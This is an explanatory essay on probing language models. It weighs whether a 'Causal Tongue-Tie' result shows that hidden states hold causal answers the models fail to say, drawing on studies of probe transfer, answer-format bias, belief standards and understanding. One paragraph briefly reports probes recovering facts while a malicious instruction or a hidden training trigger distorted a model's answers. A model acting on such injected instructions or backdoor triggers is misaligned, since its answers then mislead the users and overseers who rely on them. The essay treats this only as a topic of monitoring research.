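Ding and Zhang say in their definition that they do not claim understanding. They also rule out "complete causal reasoning" in their limitations section, and in their ethics statement they ask readers not to cite the result as evidence that a model truly understands causality. But their phrase "the hidden state knows" and the name "Causal Tongue-Tie" suggest a speaker who has the answer ready and can't get it out. Two sets of their results help show whether that picture is accurate: how the probe does when the questions change, and how the model does when the question takes another form.

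### How far one probe carries

If a hidden state held the answer in a general form, one probe could read it however the question was worded. In Ding and Zhang's test with five wordings, the scores average 0.672 but vary widely. Each row below is one probe for Qwen2.5-7B, fitted on the wording in the first column.

| Fitted on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
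| Original | – | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Short | 0.838 | – | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | – | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | – | 0.569 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.450 | – |

Four of the 20 scores are exactly 0.500. A probe gets that score by giving every prompt the same answer, if the 160 prompts in each test are split evenly between the two answers. The new wording probably moved all the weighted sums to one side of the decision boundary. The direction might still separate the two answers, and adjusting the probe's offset on a few prompts in the new wording might be enough to fix the probe. The signal would then be shared more widely than the table suggests, but anyone reading the state would need to know the wording in advance.

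Moving a probe from CLadder to CounterBench changes the vocabulary as well as the wording. The transferred probe does best at layer 24, where it scores 0.844 on direct causes and 0.913 on indirect ones, while probes fitted on CounterBench itself score 0.981 and 0.988. That is about 25 errors instead of 3 on direct causes, and 14 instead of 2 on indirect ones. Ding and Zhang call this loss negligible compared with the gap between probe and spoken answer, but at layer 16 the probe barely transfers. Adding the anti-commonsense questions to the training data at layer 24 hardly helped (0.800 and 0.919), which suggests that the probe needs other kinds of question, not just more from CLadder.

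In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used probes to recover which attributes belonged to whom in passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Linear probes identified the names and attributes from the hidden states of Tulu-2-13b. A second step matched each attribute to a person by comparing a part of their hidden states that is similar when the passage links them, as in "Alice lives in Laos". The researchers built the probes from template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories.

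They scored the results with the Jaccard index, the number of facts in both the decoded and the true set divided by the number in either. If a passage has six facts and the probe returns six, five of them right, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. On the stories and translations, the probes scored within 10% of the result from asking the model directly. So probes don't always depend on a template. But who lives where is easier to read off a passage than the answer to a causal question, so these results don't show that a better causal probe exists.

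### The same questions in other formats

Ding and Zhang argue that the Yes/No format, rather than a lack of information, causes the wrong answers. They kept the body of each prompt and changed only how the model had to answer. With the plain question "Did c cause e?", Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.263 of the anti-commonsense items correctly. Two arrow-based formats raised this to 0.588 and 0.713. It reached 0.988 when the model chose between option A, "c → e", and option B, "e → c".

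The increase is striking, but the correct arrow is always option A, so a model that chose A every time would score 1.000. Ding and Zhang have one result against such a habit. The model chose A only 37.5% of the time when option A was "Yes, c causes e" and option B was "No, c does not cause e". So it doesn't always choose the first option, but it might still choose the first of two arrows, or the arrow that names the events in the same order as the story. Swapping the options in half the prompts would test whether it chooses the first arrow because of its position.

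The arrow choice and the Yes/No question also test different things. The story in which smoking prevents lung cancer contradicts everyday knowledge about whether smoking raises or lowers the risk, but not about the direction of influence, which runs from smoking to cancer in both. A choice between "smoking → cancer" and "cancer → smoking" therefore removes the conflict that makes the item anti-commonsense. If the effect is invented, such as a hat's colour affecting wilting, neither arrow fits everyday knowledge, so the model has little reason to prefer the wrong one. In both cases, a model can choose the right arrow without having worked out the answer to the Yes/No question.

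The plain question also has a fixed correct answer, Yes, so 0.263 is the share of Yes answers. In the main experiment, the same model answered Yes to 70% of the anti-commonsense questions. Changing the wording was enough to turn a bias towards Yes into a bias towards No. Ding and Zhang interpret the No answers as a return to common sense, and point out that the model is often confident in them. In one check, it gave more than 97% of the probability to a single token on 41.3% of the items.

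A general reluctance to say Yes explains both models' scores better than a preference for familiar facts. Such a preference should make the commonsense questions easy, because common sense supports the correct answer there, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.537 on them in the ordinary format. When asked the plain causal question, the version without instruction tuning scored 0.388 on commonsense items and 0.312 on anti-commonsense items, a difference of six questions out of 80.

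Some of the No answers may be reasonable. When Ding and Zhang asked about a "real" cause instead, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 0.688 to 0.237. A careful person asked whether smoking *really* prevents lung cancer might say No because they took the question to be about the world and not the story. With the plain causal question, Qwen2.5-72B, their largest model, would not count as tongue-tied, because 0.688 is above the limit of 0.60 that Ding and Zhang set.

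Prompting also changes the answers. For the "real cause" question, worked examples with written-out reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.113 to 0.787. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples supply. If that rule was to answer according to the story, the model could already say Yes but had not read the question as intended. But adding the model's own correct choice of arrow to the prompt as a sentence left the score at 0.113. The model still answered No with the correct direction stated in the prompt, so getting the information out of the hidden state can't have been the only obstacle.

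### Gaps between probe and output in other tasks

Similar gaps occur where word order can't explain the probe's success. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² or 580). A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the first number was larger. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of the models.

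| Model | Probe | Spoken | Spoken after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever the values were. Yuchi and colleagues attribute this to superficial imitation of the single worked example in the prompt. The size of the gap then reflects a fixed habit, as it did for the models that answered Yes to every causal question.

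The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled pairs while the model saw one example. Fine-tuning gave the models labelled pairs too, and average spoken accuracy over all seven rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. It remains unclear whether they learned to report a comparison they had already been making or learned to make a new one. In the last column, the training objective also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the comparison:

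L(total) = L(language) + 0.02 · L(probe)

This raised the average to 94.8%, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. The result is only indirect evidence for this, because the extra term changes the whole network during training. They acknowledge that they did not edit the states of a running model to see how its answers changed.

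Their probes for the size of a number also transferred poorly between notations. A probe fitted on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals, even though a probe fitted on both exceeded 0.998. Training on a mixture can find a direction that works for everything in it, but training on one kind of text does not favor that direction over others that work equally well on that text.

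Feng and colleagues have a better case for saying that a model had the answer but gave a different one. They tested their probes while a malicious instruction, a hidden trigger from training or a gender stereotype distorted the model's answers. The facts they decoded matched the passage more closely than the model's answers did. Their method assumes that the model reliably answers comprehension questions about such passages under normal conditions, so there is evidence apart from the probe that it can give the right answer. The causal study has no such baseline, because Qwen2.5-7B was already near chance on ordinary commonsense questions.

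Another approach is to look directly for information that a model is disposed to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a readout called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it averages over 1,000 prompts how a small change in a hidden state affects the final states at the same and later positions. The result is a matrix J, and the readout is

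lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

where U is the output layer's table of weights and norm is the usual rescaling. The readout ranks words by how strongly the state disposes the model to say them, now or later. The directions it finds make up only a small part of what the layers represent. With those directions suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

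A probe can read from everything in a state, including the large part that the model isn't disposed to report. Ding and Zhang tried to test whether the answer was in that part by applying the output layer to intermediate states, but their check assumes that every layer writes information in the same format. The Jacobian lens doesn't assume this, so applying it to the causal questions would be a fairer test of whether the model is on its way to saying the answer. The test would have to use layers later than layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B, because the lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

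### What a belief would require

Saying that a model "knows" an answer implies at least that it believes the answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each of them to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. The argument for this criterion is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The probe on causal questions is accurate, but the model's spoken answers are near chance, so the supposed belief has no good performance to explain.

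**Coherence** means that the beliefs fit together. Someone who believes that A is to the left of B should also believe that B is to the right of A, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change whether they believe it. The true/false classifiers that failed on negated statements lacked coherence. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negations. The causal probe's trouble with new wordings is also a failure of coherence. Nobody has tested the probe on combinations, such as whether it accepts "smoking prevents cancer and rain causes floods" exactly when it accepts both halves.

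**Uniformity** means that one method of decoding works across subjects. A direction that stood for "true" in geography and "false" in arithmetic would not qualify. The transfer to CounterBench at layers 20 to 28 is modest evidence of uniformity within causal questions. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is pragmatic, since researchers would find it hard to work with a representation that differed from subject to subject. A critic could fairly reply that a model's beliefs don't depend on how convenient they are to measure.

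**Use** means that the representation guides the model's output as a belief would. In their example, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. This requires more than a change in a Yes or No answer. The equivalent in the smoking story would be to edit the hidden state and check whether the model changes its advice to a character who fears lung cancer.

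Even a representation that met all four requirements might not be a belief about the world. A reader of a novel can keep track of what is true in the story without believing any of it. The causal probe succeeds when its output follows the story, so on anti-commonsense questions that output would often be false if taken as the model's belief about reality. Provided the probe isn't relying on word order, it would be more accurate to say that the hidden state tracks what the story implies than that it "knows" the answer.

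### Accounts of understanding

Understanding something takes more than believing it. A student can believe that altitude affects temperature because a teacher said so, yet have no idea why it does. Philosophers usually expect a person who understands to see how facts relate to each other, handle new cases, and say what would happen if something were different, and many would add the ability to explain.

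Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three levels, and argue that language models have internal mechanisms at each:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of one thing. A direction in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
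- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things into facts and keeps the facts up to date. OthelloGPT's record of the board is the main example. Training without any games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, did not stop the model from making legal moves in them. Editing its record of a square changed which moves it made.
- **Principled understanding** replaces separate facts with the rule behind them.

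The example for the third level is a small transformer that learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that the network had come to treat each number a as an angle, 2πka/113 for several whole numbers k, and to combine angles with the formula

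cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Angles start again after a full turn, so the remainder comes out automatically. Adding 55 and 71 gives 126 steps on a circle of 113, which ends at 13. Beckmann and Queloz say that this network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding. That will seem generous to anyone who expects understanding to carry over to other tasks, since the network can only do these sums. But they distinguish this "crystallized" understanding from the "fluid" kind, in which a model finds a new rule during use.

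They also discuss an objection that applies directly to probes. A climate model contains no variable for jet streams, yet a classifier could detect jet streams in its numbers, and nobody would say that the model understands them. For OthelloGPT, they reply that the board is linearly readable, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that edits to the board change the moves. Only linear readability is well supported for the causal questions, and it is the weakest of the three replies.

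Beckmann and Queloz also offer the best defence of something like tongue-tie. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some principled and some shallow. In studies of logical syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed the logical form, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the content often overrode it. If causal questions work the same way, a model could follow the evidence internally and still give the wrong answer. To show this, Ding and Zhang would need to identify the competing mechanisms, suppress the shallow one, and find that the spoken answers then follow the evidence.

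In *Causal Parrots*, the sceptics Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal statements from text. According to a theorem about causal inference, observational data cannot settle causal questions without further assumptions, but text can contain answers that someone else has already worked out. They note that people can learn how altitude affects temperature by measuring both at many places or by reading about it in an encyclopedia, and suggest that only the first deserves to be called "understanding".

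Yu and Zhou's experiments with placeholder names give this some support. Besides the five smaller models described earlier, they tested nine with 70 to 671 billion parameters, including several from 2025 and 2026. Replacing the variable names lowered these larger models' accuracy on intervention questions by an average of 6.7 percentage points, nearly as much as for the smaller models. Accuracy fell most where everyday causal knowledge is strong, by 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 on stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 points on stories about water.

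Yu and Zhou report much bigger losses on two commonsense benchmarks, 29.6 and 18.0 points, but they replaced every noun in those questions. A person would also struggle with "What would have happened if the X₁ had not eaten the X₂?", so these losses provide little evidence about causal reasoning. They also instructed the larger models to output only the answer. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored about 95% on anti-commonsense questions, which is hard to explain as reciting familiar facts.

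A model can't have learned the answers to anti-commonsense questions, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, from an encyclopedia. If a probe recovers the causal answer to these questions, the information must come from the prompt rather than from memory. The model could still be repeating the prompt, because CLadder prompts state which variable affects which, and a probe for the direction of an effect may need only that information.

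The parrot argument also relies on a sharper contrast between measuring and reading than exists. People learn most of what they know about causes from others, and we don't usually deny that they understand it. We expect them to be able to use it, for example by packing a coat for a trip up a mountain. Zečević and colleagues themselves define a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right causal fact, wherever the fact came from. By that definition, a parrot can be causal for questions it has heard answered, so distinguishing understanding from reciting requires testing it on questions it hasn't heard answered.

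### Readable pairings and unfamiliar nouns

An experiment on word learning shows that a near-perfect probe can imply little about new cases. Children who learn that balls are round and blocks are square also learn the general rule that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small transformers (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) learn this rule too. The models trained on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each noun always went with the same word for shape, while the words for colour and texture varied.

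A linear probe at layer 6 of the largest models identified the shape that belonged to a trained noun with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% with shuffled labels. The models also chose the right shape over a wrong one every time for trained nouns, but only 51.0% to 51.8% of the time for new nouns, where chance is 50%.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test asked which of two shapes belonged to a noun the model had never seen, and nothing in the prompt indicated the answer. Even a child who understood that names go with shapes would have had to guess. In a fairer test, the model first read one sentence about the new noun. The correct shape then rose in the model's ranking from an average position of 5.65 to 4.28, but it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The model had apparently picked up the recently mentioned word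 without linking it to the noun. It may have failed to link them because training had never adjusted the new nouns' input vectors and their hidden states were practically identical.

A version in which some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape gives better evidence of shallow learning. The models chose the right texture 98–100% of the time with the usual sentence pattern, but only 14–24% of the time when given the noun alone. Their answers depended on the sentence pattern, much as the causal probes depend on the wording they were fitted on.

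The answer format also mattered. Every model chose correctly between two shapes for trained nouns, but in four of the five training runs the correct shape was never the model's most likely next word. A probe and a two-way choice can therefore both succeed while free output fails completely. In this case, memorizing the noun-shape pairings was enough for both to succeed.

### A ladder of claims

The table orders claims about a hidden state's answer by how much evidence they need. The last column gives a case where one claim holds but the next does not.

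| Claim | Evidence it needs | Case that stops there |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is **decodable on these items** | Held-out accuracy above chance and above a readout of likely shortcuts | A probe that recognises familiar stories but fails when an edit reverses the answer |
| The state **encodes** the answer in Ding and Zhang's sense | Recovery and reversal by the same probe, with both controls at chance | A readout that only checks whether the evidence contains "causes" or "prevents" |
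| The answer is **decodable in general** | The same probe, at a layer chosen in advance, works on new wordings, vocabulary and datasets | The number in Su and Zhang's example that a probe reads perfectly and the classifier ignores |
| The model **uses** it | Editing the information changes the output as predicted, and comparable edits do not | OthelloGPT's board, which guides its moves although the model can't describe it |
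| The model **can say** it | Correct answers in several formats, with the order of options and the correct answer varied | A causal fact recited from an encyclopedia |
| The model **believes** it | Consistency across negations, paraphrases and combinations, and effects on different tasks | A student who accepts on trust that altitude affects temperature |
| The model **understands** it | Correct predictions for new cases and changed conditions, derived from a principle, with explanations that match how it reached them | – |

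The order is only a guide, because evidence for a higher claim does not always establish the lower ones. A model could answer causal questions correctly in every format even if no linear probe recovered the answer from the chosen layer. There would then be good evidence for the fifth step but none for the first. A score on the first step, however close to 1.000, is also not evidence for the last.
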